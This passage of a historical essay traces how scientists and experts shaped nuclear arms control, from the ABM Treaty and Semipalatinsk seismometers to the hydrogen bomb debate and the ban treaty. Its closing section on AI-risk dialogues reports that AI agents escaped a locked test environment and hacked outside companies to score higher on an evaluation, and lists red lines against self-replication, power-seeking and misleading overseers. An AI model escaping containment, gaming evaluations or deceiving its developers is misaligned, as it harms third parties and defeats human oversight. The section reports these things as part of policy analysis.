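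But the Soviet government's interests had changed too. In 1967 it had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, but it had nearly caught up by the time talks opened in 1969. Time's *Arms Control* cites the Soviet specialist Georgy Arbatov's view that the arms race became easier to limit once there was no longer a significant gap. The United States had also decided to build its own missile defence, which Soviet planners had reason to think might outperform theirs, and a treaty would stop it.

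Domestic opposition gave President Nixon reason to trade away a missile defence programme that he might not have been able to complete. Residents of several cities protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near them, and scientists testified against the system in Congress. In August 1969 an amendment to stop deployment failed in the Senate on a tied vote.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) suggests that successful treaties usually serve several purposes at once. In its account, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty served disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. Officials who disagreed about the purpose could therefore support the same text. On this view, the scientists supplied one good reason for the treaty, but that reason didn't have to convince everyone who helped bring the treaty about.

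### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped revive the question of underground testing in the 1980s. He accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power three months later, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it doubted that a ban could be verified.

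At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group install seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was already promoting a joint project to monitor both countries' sites. Velikhov and von Hippel organised a meeting in Moscow the following May to plan the project.

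On 28 May 1986, the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement to set up three monitoring stations around the principal test site in each country. NRDC's purpose, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to demonstrate that verification was "not an obstacle" to a test ban. The Soviet Union had objected to foreign monitors for decades, but *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that the first station near the Soviet site began operating on 9 July, six weeks after the agreement.

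Both governments limited the project. In July Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the Soviet authorities hadn't decided whether the Americans could record any tests held after the moratorium. He suspected that they did not want their explosions measured precisely. In October the newspaper reported that Reagan administration officials would not let Soviet scientists visit the monitoring sites in the United States, because the scientists did not represent the Soviet government. Some Americans, however, suspected the scientists of being too closely tied to that government.

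The project is probably the strongest case for scientists' influence. The American government had made no proposal for the Soviet side to accept, and a private group obtained what diplomats had failed to get for nearly 30 years. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* pointed out that, within weeks of Moscow's approval, the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. The timing alone doesn't prove that the approval led to the agreement. In 1987 the scientists set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to study how well the stations detected them. Yet the United States continued nuclear testing until 1992. The seismometers had weakened one objection to a ban, but the administration also wanted to test new weapons and check old ones.

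### Did Soviet delegates speak for themselves?

Soviet scientists could not travel abroad or promise access to a test site without official permission. Critics of Pugwash therefore suspected that its Soviet members repeated their government's position while Western members spoke freely. If so, one government might be using private citizens to put pressure on another through an apparently unofficial agreement.

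There is good evidence that Soviet delegates followed instructions, especially at official talks. In May 1960 the seismologist Mikhail Sadovsky conceded at a technical meeting in Geneva that identifying small explosions remained difficult. Jacobson and Stein call this perhaps the most candid Soviet admission of the problem of the entire negotiations. A planned summit in Paris had collapsed by then, and within days the Soviet negotiator announced that there would be no test explosions for research on Soviet territory. Sadovsky's scientific opinion had probably not changed in those few days, but at the group's last meeting he said that such explosions were unnecessary without a control system.

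Pugwash was less official, but it had similar problems. In 1962 Brennan heard Talensky claim that the Soviet Union now had many mobile weapons, and thought Talensky might have said it so that Americans would report it to Washington. At the London conference, the head of the Soviet delegation gave a speech blaming Western imperialism, which Brennan believed embarrassed some of the speaker's colleagues. The 1986 project needed approval from the Soviet leadership, which endorsed the agreement, appointed Velikhov to head the Soviet team and instructed the foreign ministry to inform the Americans.

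Pugwash also had to worry about its first patron, Cyrus Eaton. In September 1960 he told reporters that "his" next conference would take place in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. According to the historian Carola Sachse, the three American members of the conference's committee reacted most strongly. They evidently feared that Eaton would make them look like Soviet sympathisers.

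The best reply to the suspicion about Soviet delegates is that their connection to the state was part of what made them useful. The 1972 memorandum that Evangelista found attributes Pugwash's value to people who knew the problems well and could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible. A Soviet scientist with no official contacts might have spoken more freely but could not have delivered a proposal to anyone with influence. American participants had connections too. A Pentagon official sent the 1962 conference copies of a speech by the deputy defence secretary, and Brennan helped hand them to Soviet delegates.

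Listeners could also learn from a statement without believing it. Talensky did not read English, yet he knew American theories about protecting missiles by moving them. Brennan inferred that somebody in Moscow was translating or discussing this work, even if the claim about existing weapons was false. Similarly, one seismologist on the 1986 project told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he strongly suspected the Soviet side of having motives beyond science, but that the experiments could still be valuable. A seismometer gives the same reading whatever its host's motives are, if nobody interferes with it.

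### Scientists, state interest or protest

In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista (1999) draws on Russian archives and interviews with Soviet and Western participants to argue that scientists' contacts across borders influenced policy on testing, missile defence and conventional forces. A review in Physics Today, also titled *Unarmed Forces*, describes the argument as powerful. The book's main strength is that it examines how ideas moved inside the Soviet system, where Western scientists could rarely see what happened to their proposals.

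The 1972 memorandum is the clearest archival document for this account. Millionshchikov wrote it for the Academy's own leaders, so it was not propaganda for Western readers, but he had an interest in making Pugwash look productive to the body that supported Soviet participation. He credited Pugwash with six agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a lot for any conference. Minutes showing that a Soviet leader changed his mind after hearing a scientist's argument would be better evidence.

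Pugwash sometimes relied on even weaker evidence. Pugwash (1964) wrote in a newsletter that there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a Soviet proposal at the United Nations to keep a minimum number of missiles during disarmament. Its evidence was the close match between ideas at its conferences and those at the official talks. But officials and scientists were reading the same literature and thinking about the same problem, so they might have reached similar conclusions independently.

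Adler argues that American experts developed the idea of arms control, that their government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and that it then spread to the Soviet Union and shaped the 1972 treaty. He also gives politicians an important role, since they had to choose these experts over others. The evidence for the American part of his account is good, because many of the experts published their ideas and later held office. The historian James Cameron likewise finds that the 1972 agreements fitted the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of arms control well. Adler's account of how Soviet leaders came to accept the theory is less secure, because he published in 1992, when scholars had seen few Soviet records.

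The rival explanation is that governments limited weapons when it suited them. Khrushchev complained in 1960 that missiles "are not cucumbers" and that a country needed only so many. Evangelista himself lists cost, fear of war and roughly equal arsenals among the influences on Soviet–American cooperation. The advice Eisenhower received in 1958 about preserving a technical lead is direct documentary evidence of American self-interest.

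Verification fits this explanation particularly well. The 1963 treaty covered tests that states could detect from outside, and the 1972 treaty covered large radars and launch sites that they could photograph by satellite. Neither required foreign inspectors. The governments failed to conclude agreements that did, such as a ban on underground tests. Satellites may therefore have done more for the missile defence treaty than any conference could. But they do not explain why the governments thought limiting defences was desirable, an idea that was far from obvious, as Kosygin's reaction showed.

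The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the main credit to mass protest. In his three-volume *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, he uses peace groups' papers, government records and interviews to argue that public opposition restrained leaders who would otherwise have continued the arms race. In his account, scientists mattered partly because they gave protesters reliable information.

The test ban supports him in two ways. First, Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed Eisenhower, report that he planned to announce the resumption of testing if Richard Nixon won the 1960 election, so that his successor would not have to take such an unpopular step. This is strong evidence that public opinion made testing politically damaging for a president, although Eisenhower was prepared to accept the damage. Second, the treaty addressed the public's worry about fallout. It removed the main source of new fallout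 but let both sides continue developing weapons, which was a poor result for scientists who wanted to stop the arms race.

Protest explains less about the details, because demonstrators could demand an end to testing but did not calculate how many stations a network needed or why five should receive a clear signal. The most plausible success of the largest protests came later, with the 1987 treaty removing intermediate-range missiles. The Nation calls that treaty both a response to and a result of the mass movements of the 1980s. The treaty removed missiles from Europe, as those movements wanted, but Gorbachev's need to reduce military spending could also help explain this.

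The three explanations are compatible, and the 1963 treaty probably depended on all three factors. Public anger gave leaders a reason to act, they learned from the technical studies which tests they could monitor, and continued underground testing made the agreement acceptable to their armed forces. The scientists' influence is easiest to detect in specific proposals, such as the black boxes, because historians can trace the idea through a dated text. It is harder to detect in a leader's decision to sign, because historians would need to know what he would have done if the scientists had not been involved.

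## Expert advice that nuclear-armed governments rejected

Scientists with friends in office had some success in the test-ban and missile defence talks, but governments have also rejected advice from people with better access than most Pugwash members had. Often governments accepted only the parts that suited them.

### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel, June 1945

By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its work for the Manhattan Project, and some of its scientists began to think about what would follow. Seven of them formed a committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate in physics. Its members included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report. On 11 June *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised the government against using the bomb on Japan without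 warning.

The Franck Report mainly warned of an arms race after the war. It argued that secrecy could not prevent one for more than a few years, because physicists elsewhere already knew the basic science. A monopoly on uranium could not prevent one either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and almost certainly had some. Greater industrial strength would let the United States build more bombs, but these would not protect its crowded cities from a surprise attack. The remaining option was international control, which depended on trust. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it would find it hard to win that trust.

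They therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the allied nations in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards, if the allies and the American public approved. If international control instead had little chance, they thought the United States should generally delay even a demonstration to lengthen its lead in the arms race. They considered a surprise attack that summer a mistake under either assumption.

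Some of the committee's forecasts were good. It expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The section on control was much less developed. The committee suggested rationing uranium ore or accounting for every pound mined, and perhaps diluting bomb material so that a state would need two or three years to make it usable again.

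The decision belonged to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and President Truman. Stimson's advisory group, the Interim Committee, had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where an aide told him falsely that Stimson was out of town. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, attached a note complaining that Franck's committee had not considered the lives the bomb might save.

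Stimson may never have read the Franck Report. According to *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016), he responded to it by asking his scientific advisers for their opinion, but the Nuclear Museum considers it uncertain whether he saw the report. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes a summary of the report's arguments that an assistant sent to Stimson on 26 June, after the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its decision.

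Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer made up the panel of scientific advisers. On 16 June 1945, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, they told Stimson that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added that scientists had no special competence in political, social or military problems, although their recommendation involved all three.

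Three of the Panel's four members had already won Nobel prizes. On the Franck Committee only Franck had, though Seaborg would win one in 1951. A count of laureates would therefore have favored the Panel's advice to use the bomb, but the Panel's main advantage was its access to decision-makers. Its members had met with the Interim Committee on 31 May, Stimson had asked for their view, and one of them had forwarded the Franck Committee's report with his objections attached.

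Franck's committee wanted a demonstration for allied governments, to make control of the bomb possible after the war, but the Panel considered whether a demonstration for Japan would end the war. According to von Hippel and Yoshida, a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have lit the sky for a few seconds and left no lasting evidence of its force. A bomb over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of the capital would have flattened and burned trees across an area three kilometres wide. They think the forest explosion might possibly have done as much to end the war as destroying two distant cities. They are more doubtful that Franck's plan would have prevented an arms race, given Stalin's paranoia.

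Truman did not fully follow even the Panel's advice. The Panel had recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and inviting suggestions on how to cooperate. The Interim Committee agreed that Truman should inform Stalin, but at Potsdam in July Truman told him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Officials followed the Panel's advice closely where it agreed with their plans, so the Panel may have had little influence.

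Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, proposed on 27 June that Japan be given a preliminary warning, but his proposal had no effect. In July Szilard collected signatures from scientists in Chicago for a petition to Truman, who did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

All of them were arguing against a plan that had already taken years of work. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Burr cites, holds that Truman never questioned the assumption that he would use the bomb. Stimson (1947) wrote in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that the project's entire purpose was to produce a military weapon, and that nothing else could have justified its wartime cost. Franck's committee had anticipated this argument and answered that Americans accepted holding poison gas in reserve and would understand doing the same with the bomb. Few officials were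 likely to find that persuasive while American soldiers were dying in the Pacific every week.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The General Advisory Committee had easy access to officials. The law established it to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, and Truman had appointed its members, including Oppenheimer, its chairman. On 29 and 30 October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, it met to consider an all-out effort to build the "super", or hydrogen bomb. All nine members attended except Seaborg, who was in Europe.

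General Advisory Committee (1949) discussed a design in which an ordinary atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. It estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked. Deuterium was cheap, so the size of the explosion was limited only by how much of it a plane or ship could carry.

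The majority expected a super to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but to destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. The two ranges fit a standard rule. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the energy to the power of two thirds:

100^(2/3) ≈ 22 and 1,000^(2/3) = 100

A bomb with a thousand times the energy would destroy about as much as a hundred ordinary atomic bombs dropped well apart. The committee could not tell whether the super would do this more cheaply. The military case for it was therefore weaker than its huge energy implied, at least for a country that already had a stockpile of atomic bombs.

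All eight members opposed an all-out effort, but they disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". They thought it might become a weapon of genocide, and that reprisals with atomic bombs would be comparably effective if the Soviet Union used a super bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted renunciation to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that Truman invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the pledge could work even without inspectors because existing instruments would very probably detect a rival's test.

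In the transcript of his later security hearing printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that the majority of the committee had opposed the programme itself, although accounts often say that the committee opposed only a crash programme. In the same report, they asked for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and for studies of how to expand the production of bomb material, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

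The five atomic energy commissioners sent Truman this advice in November, along with a divided opinion of their own. Their memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, submitted by the Commission's chairman, Lilienthal (1949), records three votes against developing the weapon at that time. The other two commissioners wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and build the bomb if that failed. One of them, Gordon Dean, argued that renouncing it would give the Soviet Union a possible monopoly and might shake western Europe's confidence. Henry Smyth, who opposed development, pointed out that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

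The commissioners agreed that Soviet scientists knew the ideas behind the bomb and could probably build one in about the same time as the Americans, and that the United States would probably detect the first Soviet test. Both sides of the debate could use these points. The commissioners also warned Truman that a congressional committee was preparing to press for the bomb, and that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project".

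On 31 January 1950 Truman directed the Commission to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). The word "continue" made a disputed decision sound routine. By the usual account, his final meeting with advisers lasted seven minutes, and he mainly wanted to know whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. The same day he ordered a review of American objectives in peace and war, in a directive that the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes. Lilienthal had wanted such a review before any decision on the bomb.

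The Soviet atomic test was probably the main reason the advice failed, since the super had not been a major issue before then. The scientists' inconsistency and disagreement also weakened their case. *In any light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how Oppenheimer and Fermi endorsed the super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported work on it again from 1947 and turned against it in the autumn of 1949. Edward Teller supported it throughout, and Lawrence campaigned for it in 1949, so officials could find eminent physicists on either side.

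The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device the next year and a full one in 1955. The physicist Herbert York later argued that the Americans could safely have waited, relying on large fission bombs while they caught up. Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, which introduces his 1975 article, calls the committee's advice "basically correct". Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet weapon, thought that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Both may have been right, since restraint could have been safe for the United States even if it had no effect on Soviet decisions.

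### The Hoover meeting and its sequel, 2006–10

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating nuclear weapons but failed to reach an agreement, largely because of missile defence. Twenty years later George Shultz, Reagan's former secretary of state, and the physicist Sidney Drell held a meeting to reconsider the idea at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. On 4 January 2007 Shultz made the case for eliminating nuclear weapons in the *Wall Street Journal* with William Perry, a former secretary of defence, Henry Kissinger, another former secretary of state, and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate's armed services committee. The four were two Republicans and two Democrats, and their experience made them hard to dismiss as naive about nuclear strategy.

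They argued that deterrence was becoming less reliable as more states acquired nuclear weapons and terrorists sought them. They said the United States should adopt abolition as a goal and take practical steps towards it. They thought other countries would not see the steps as fair unless the United States adopted the goal, and that nobody would believe in the goal unless it took the steps.

As a candidate, Barack Obama endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. In Prague on 5 April 2009, as president, he committed the United States to pursuing it, though he said it might not be reached in his lifetime and promised to keep an effective arsenal in the meantime. The following month he received the four men at the White House. The practical steps had mixed results.

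| Step in the 2007 article | Result by the end of Obama's presidency |
|---|---|
| Cut nuclear forces substantially in all states that have them | New START, covering only the United States and Russia |
| Secure weapons and nuclear material worldwide | Four summits from 2010 to 2016, and several countries gave up their highly enriched uranium |
| Bring uranium enrichment under control | Plans for an international fuel bank in Kazakhstan, no general limits |
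| Increase warning time | Obama's 2010 policy review kept American alert levels largely unchanged |
| Remove short-range weapons from forward positions | No agreement with Russia |
| Ratify the test-ban treaty | No Senate vote |
| Stop producing material for weapons | Pakistan blocked treaty talks |

An eighth step, resolving the regional conflicts that lead states to seek the bomb, is too broad to score.

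New START, which Obama and the Russian president signed in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. That was about 30 per cent below the previous treaty's upper limit, although the new treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. It also allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

New START is hard to credit to the Hoover meeting. An older treaty that provided for inspections was due to expire in December 2009, so any president would have had to consider a replacement. Obama was also interested in the subject long before the meeting, and had written sympathetically about the nuclear freeze movement as a student in 1983. Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn probably helped him most by making it respectable for a president to talk about abolition. They may also have given him a reason to spend more time on securing nuclear material,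 which Nunn had worked on for years.

Most of the steps that stalled needed agreement from people the article had not persuaded. Ratifying a treaty requires the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, and New START passed by 71 votes to 26 only after the administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The test ban had much less support. In 2009 Perry chaired a congressional commission on nuclear policy whose members agreed on most subjects but not on ratifying the test ban. When Obama offered further cuts of up to a third in 2013, Russia showed little interest, and its annexation of Crimea the next year ended any prospect of early talks.

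Some experienced officials had rejected the goal of abolition from the start. Harold Brown, a former secretary of defence, and John Deutch, a former head of the CIA, replied in the same newspaper in November 2007 that adopting it would not stop other states from seeking weapons and might weaken deterrence. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that governments in a disarmed world would still know how to make bombs, so each would plan to rebuild quickly in a crisis. The first to finish would have an enormous advantage, which could make a crisis more dangerous than it is now. Supporters of abolition can reply that rebuilding would take weeks or months, whereas a leader today may have only minutes to decide whether to launch. The strength of that reply depends on whether inspectors would notice the rebuilding in time.

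### The humanitarian conferences and the ban treaty, 2013–17

Norway, Mexico and Austria tried an approach that did not require persuading a nuclear-armed government first. They invited all states to conferences to hear evidence about what nuclear explosions do to people. Norway hosted the first in Oslo in March 2013, Mexico the second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria the third in Vienna that December. Attendance grew from 127 states to 158. Doctors, climate scientists, Red Cross officials and survivors spoke. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had grown out of the physicians' organisation IPPNW, brought campaigners together.

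The chair in Oslo concluded that no state or international body could adequately help the victims of even one nuclear detonation. The Pontifical Academy's scientists had told Reagan much the same in 1981, but this time the organisers used the finding to press for new law. In Nayarit the Mexican chair called for a legally binding instrument, and in Vienna Austria pledged to work towards filling "the legal gap" on nuclear weapons. More than 120 states eventually supported the pledge.

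The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France did not attend the conferences in Oslo and Nayarit. The United States and Britain attended the one in Vienna but opposed a ban. The General Assembly nevertheless voted in December 2016 to start negotiations, and on 7 July 2017 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to one, with one abstention. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the talks, and none has joined the treaty.

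Parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may not possess, test, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another state station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state can join before it disarms if it follows a plan with a deadline for disarming. The parties are to choose an authority to verify the disarmament.

Supporters see the ban as a way to change what governments and the public consider acceptable. They compare it with the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs, which affected some manufacturers and armed forces in countries that never signed. They see little sense in designing detailed warhead inspections before any nuclear-armed state is ready to discuss them. They also argue that most states have no nuclear weapons but would still suffer from a nuclear war, so they had every right to make a rule without permission.

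Opponents reply that the treaty has not removed one warhead. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join, saying it ignored the security conditions that made deterrence necessary. Other critics argue that it puts pressure only on democracies, where campaigners can operate, and that it distracts from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Critics also say its verification is weak, an argument that proved effective in the survey experiment by Herzog and colleagues.

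The comparison with landmines has become less encouraging for supporters of a nuclear ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. If governments will abandon an established ban on a minor weapon when they feel threatened, a ban alone is unlikely to make nuclear-armed governments give up the weapons they think their survival depends on.

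Still, the American government acted as if the ban could matter. In October 2016 it urged its NATO allies to vote against negotiations and warned that a treaty could interfere with nuclear cooperation in the alliance. So far no NATO member has joined. If an ally refused to host nuclear weapons because of the treaty, that would be much better evidence of the treaty's influence than another ratification by a state that never wanted them.

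The conferences succeeded in producing a treaty within five years because the organisers chose an outcome that states without nuclear weapons could deliver themselves, so they did not need to find terms any nuclear-armed government could accept.

### Possible reasons for failure

Expert advice may fail because of a lack of access, a proposal nobody could verify, a rival's behaviour or a change of government, but none of these reasons explains all four cases.

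| Case | No insider | No verifiable proposal | A rival's behaviour | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report | Mostly true, but Bard was an insider and also failed | Demonstration was specific, control was only a sketch | Japan was still fighting | Truman was new but kept existing plans |
| Hydrogen bomb | False | Partly false: a rival's test was detectable | Soviet atomic test | None |
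| Hoover meeting | False | False for New START, true for abolition | Russia declined further cuts | Helped in 2009 |
| Ban treaty | True in nuclear-armed states | True | Russia's conduct hardened opposition that already existed | Norway lost interest, American policy stayed the same |

Access to officials is easy to overrate as an explanation for whether governments take expert advice. Oppenheimer's committee had a legal right to advise, and George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, who called in 2007 for a world free of nuclear weapons, could get an appointment with almost anyone. Yet the government rejected each group's largest request. Insiders can make sure that officials hear their advice in time, which Franck could not, but officials must still be willing to follow it.

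Verification explains the four cases better. New START, the most substantial agreement among them, came with inspectors, and the test-ban and missile defence treaties covered things that states could observe from outside. The Americans expected to be able to check the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed by detecting any Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but a test would have revealed cheating only after the Soviets had a working weapon. That was too late for someone like Dean, who feared a Soviet monopoly. York answered that the United States could catch up before the difference mattered, so they disagreed about how important a lead of a year or two was.

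A rival's behaviour clearly mattered in 1949 and after 2013. It explains the rejection of the ban treaty less well, because the five main nuclear powers were already boycotting the conferences a year before Russia annexed Crimea. Changes of government sometimes helped expert advice and sometimes hurt it. Obama's election led to the proposals in a newspaper article becoming official policy. Norway had hosted a conference that helped start the ban treaty, but it stayed out of the negotiations after a more conservative coalition took office in late 2013.

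A fifth explanation fits better than any of these, which is that the rejected advice would in every case have required governments to give up a weapon they had or were about to have. They were more willing to accept proposals that left their main plans alone, such as informing Stalin, improving battlefield weapons or securing other countries' uranium. This explanation risks becoming circular, since it could mean only that governments refuse what they don't want. It is useful only if one can identify a government's commitment to a weapon beforehand, for instance from money already spent or a deployment already scheduled. Even then, the 1972 missile defence treaty is at least a partial exception, since the United States gave up most of a system it had begun to build.

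## Closed expert dialogues on the risks of AI

AI researchers began holding closed meetings on catastrophic risk in 2015, and some have presented the nuclear scientists as their model. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Chinese and Western scientists wrote that coordination between scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War. Governments owned the weapons that physicists wanted to limit, but private companies build most of the leading AI models, so AI researchers have to persuade companies as well as states.

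### From Puerto Rico to Bletchley

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, other academics and technology executives to San Juan, Puerto Rico. The organisers kept journalists out and used the Chatham House Rule, which made sense because many researchers then feared that talk of catastrophe would make their field look foolish. The participants published an open letter and a list of research priorities for making AI reliable and beneficial, but did not ask governments for limits. The meeting got results quickly because one donor could pay for what the participants wanted. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million afterwards, and by the summer it had awarded about $7 million to 37 projects.

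The institute held another meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Participants revised a list of proposed principles, and the organisers kept only the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One was that AI systems that could rapidly become more powerful by improving or copying themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures.

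Such a threshold allows sentences that a unanimity rule would block. If each of 100 voters independently has a three per cent chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance that nobody objects is 0.97^100, or about five per cent, while the chance that at most ten object is above 99.9 per cent. The organisers could therefore keep a principle on self-improvement even if a few participants thought it far-fetched. However, the published list does not show who objected to what.

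The biologists of 1975 had an advantage over the AI researchers because the US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the biologists' research, issued safety guidelines the following year and could make its grants depend on them. No public agency had similar leverage over AI companies in 2017, so each company could decide for itself what "strict" meant.

Scientists and company heads joined governments at an official diplomatic summit on AI risk at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to a news report carried by Today in the Markets, 28 nations, including China, made broad commitments there. They also agreed to support an international scientific report, and the British government commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023).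 Six months later, 25 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that governments had not done enough since the summit. One of them, Philip Torr, said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* that it was time for "concrete commitments".

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A few weeks before Bletchley, Bengio and three other scientists convened a smaller meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The others were Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the four scientists aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform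 talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation.

The meeting became a series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed the statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now runs the dialogues with a different partner each time.

| Meeting | Main concern | Main requests |
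|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse, and AI escaping human control | Registration of powerful models, outside audits, shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risk | Five red lines, access to markets only for countries that meet global standards |
| Venice, September 2024 | Governments unprepared for an AI emergency | Emergency agreements, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
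| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive their developers | Safety checks by developers, verifiable red lines, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Criminals and terrorists using AI for cyber and biological attacks | Tests and delayed release for dangerous models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

The signatories of IDAIS (2023) asked governments to define "clear red lines" but did not draw any. They did describe the consequence of crossing one, which was the immediate termination of the system and all its copies. In Beijing they proposed five lines. No AI system should:

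- have the power to duplicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and take part
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

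Three of these lines limit what a system is able to do, which developers can test before release. The line on power limits what a system does, so a violation may become clear only after it happens. Someone also has to decide what words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" mean in practice, and nobody has been appointed to do so.

This gap mattered in July 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, apparently to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Whether they crossed the fourth line depends on how serious the harm was. OpenAI voluntarily paused some training, but no outside body had the authority to decide whether the line had been crossed.

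The later statements suggest that the signatories thought some of the lines were close to being crossed. In Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, they wrote that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. In London, they described controlled studies in which AI substantially helped people write virology protocols. But they did not declare that any of the Beijing lines had been crossed.

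The signatories of the London statement, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reproduces in full, wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability, though the statement does not use the phrase "red lines". A model above a threshold would have to be tested, and its developer might have to delay release while others repaired the weaknesses it could exploit. This is easier to carry out than a ban, since a company can comply without abandoning a model. The signatories also expected that, by about April 2027, people with very few resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had before.

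### Access in Beijing and Washington

Participants in the dialogues have presented their conclusions to Chinese officials at least twice. After the Beijing meeting they presented the red lines to senior officials and company heads, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials were enthusiastic. They did the same after the Shanghai meeting. In Venice they presented their statement to policymakers and other experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. The organisers' accounts name no serving American official at any of the first four meetings, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

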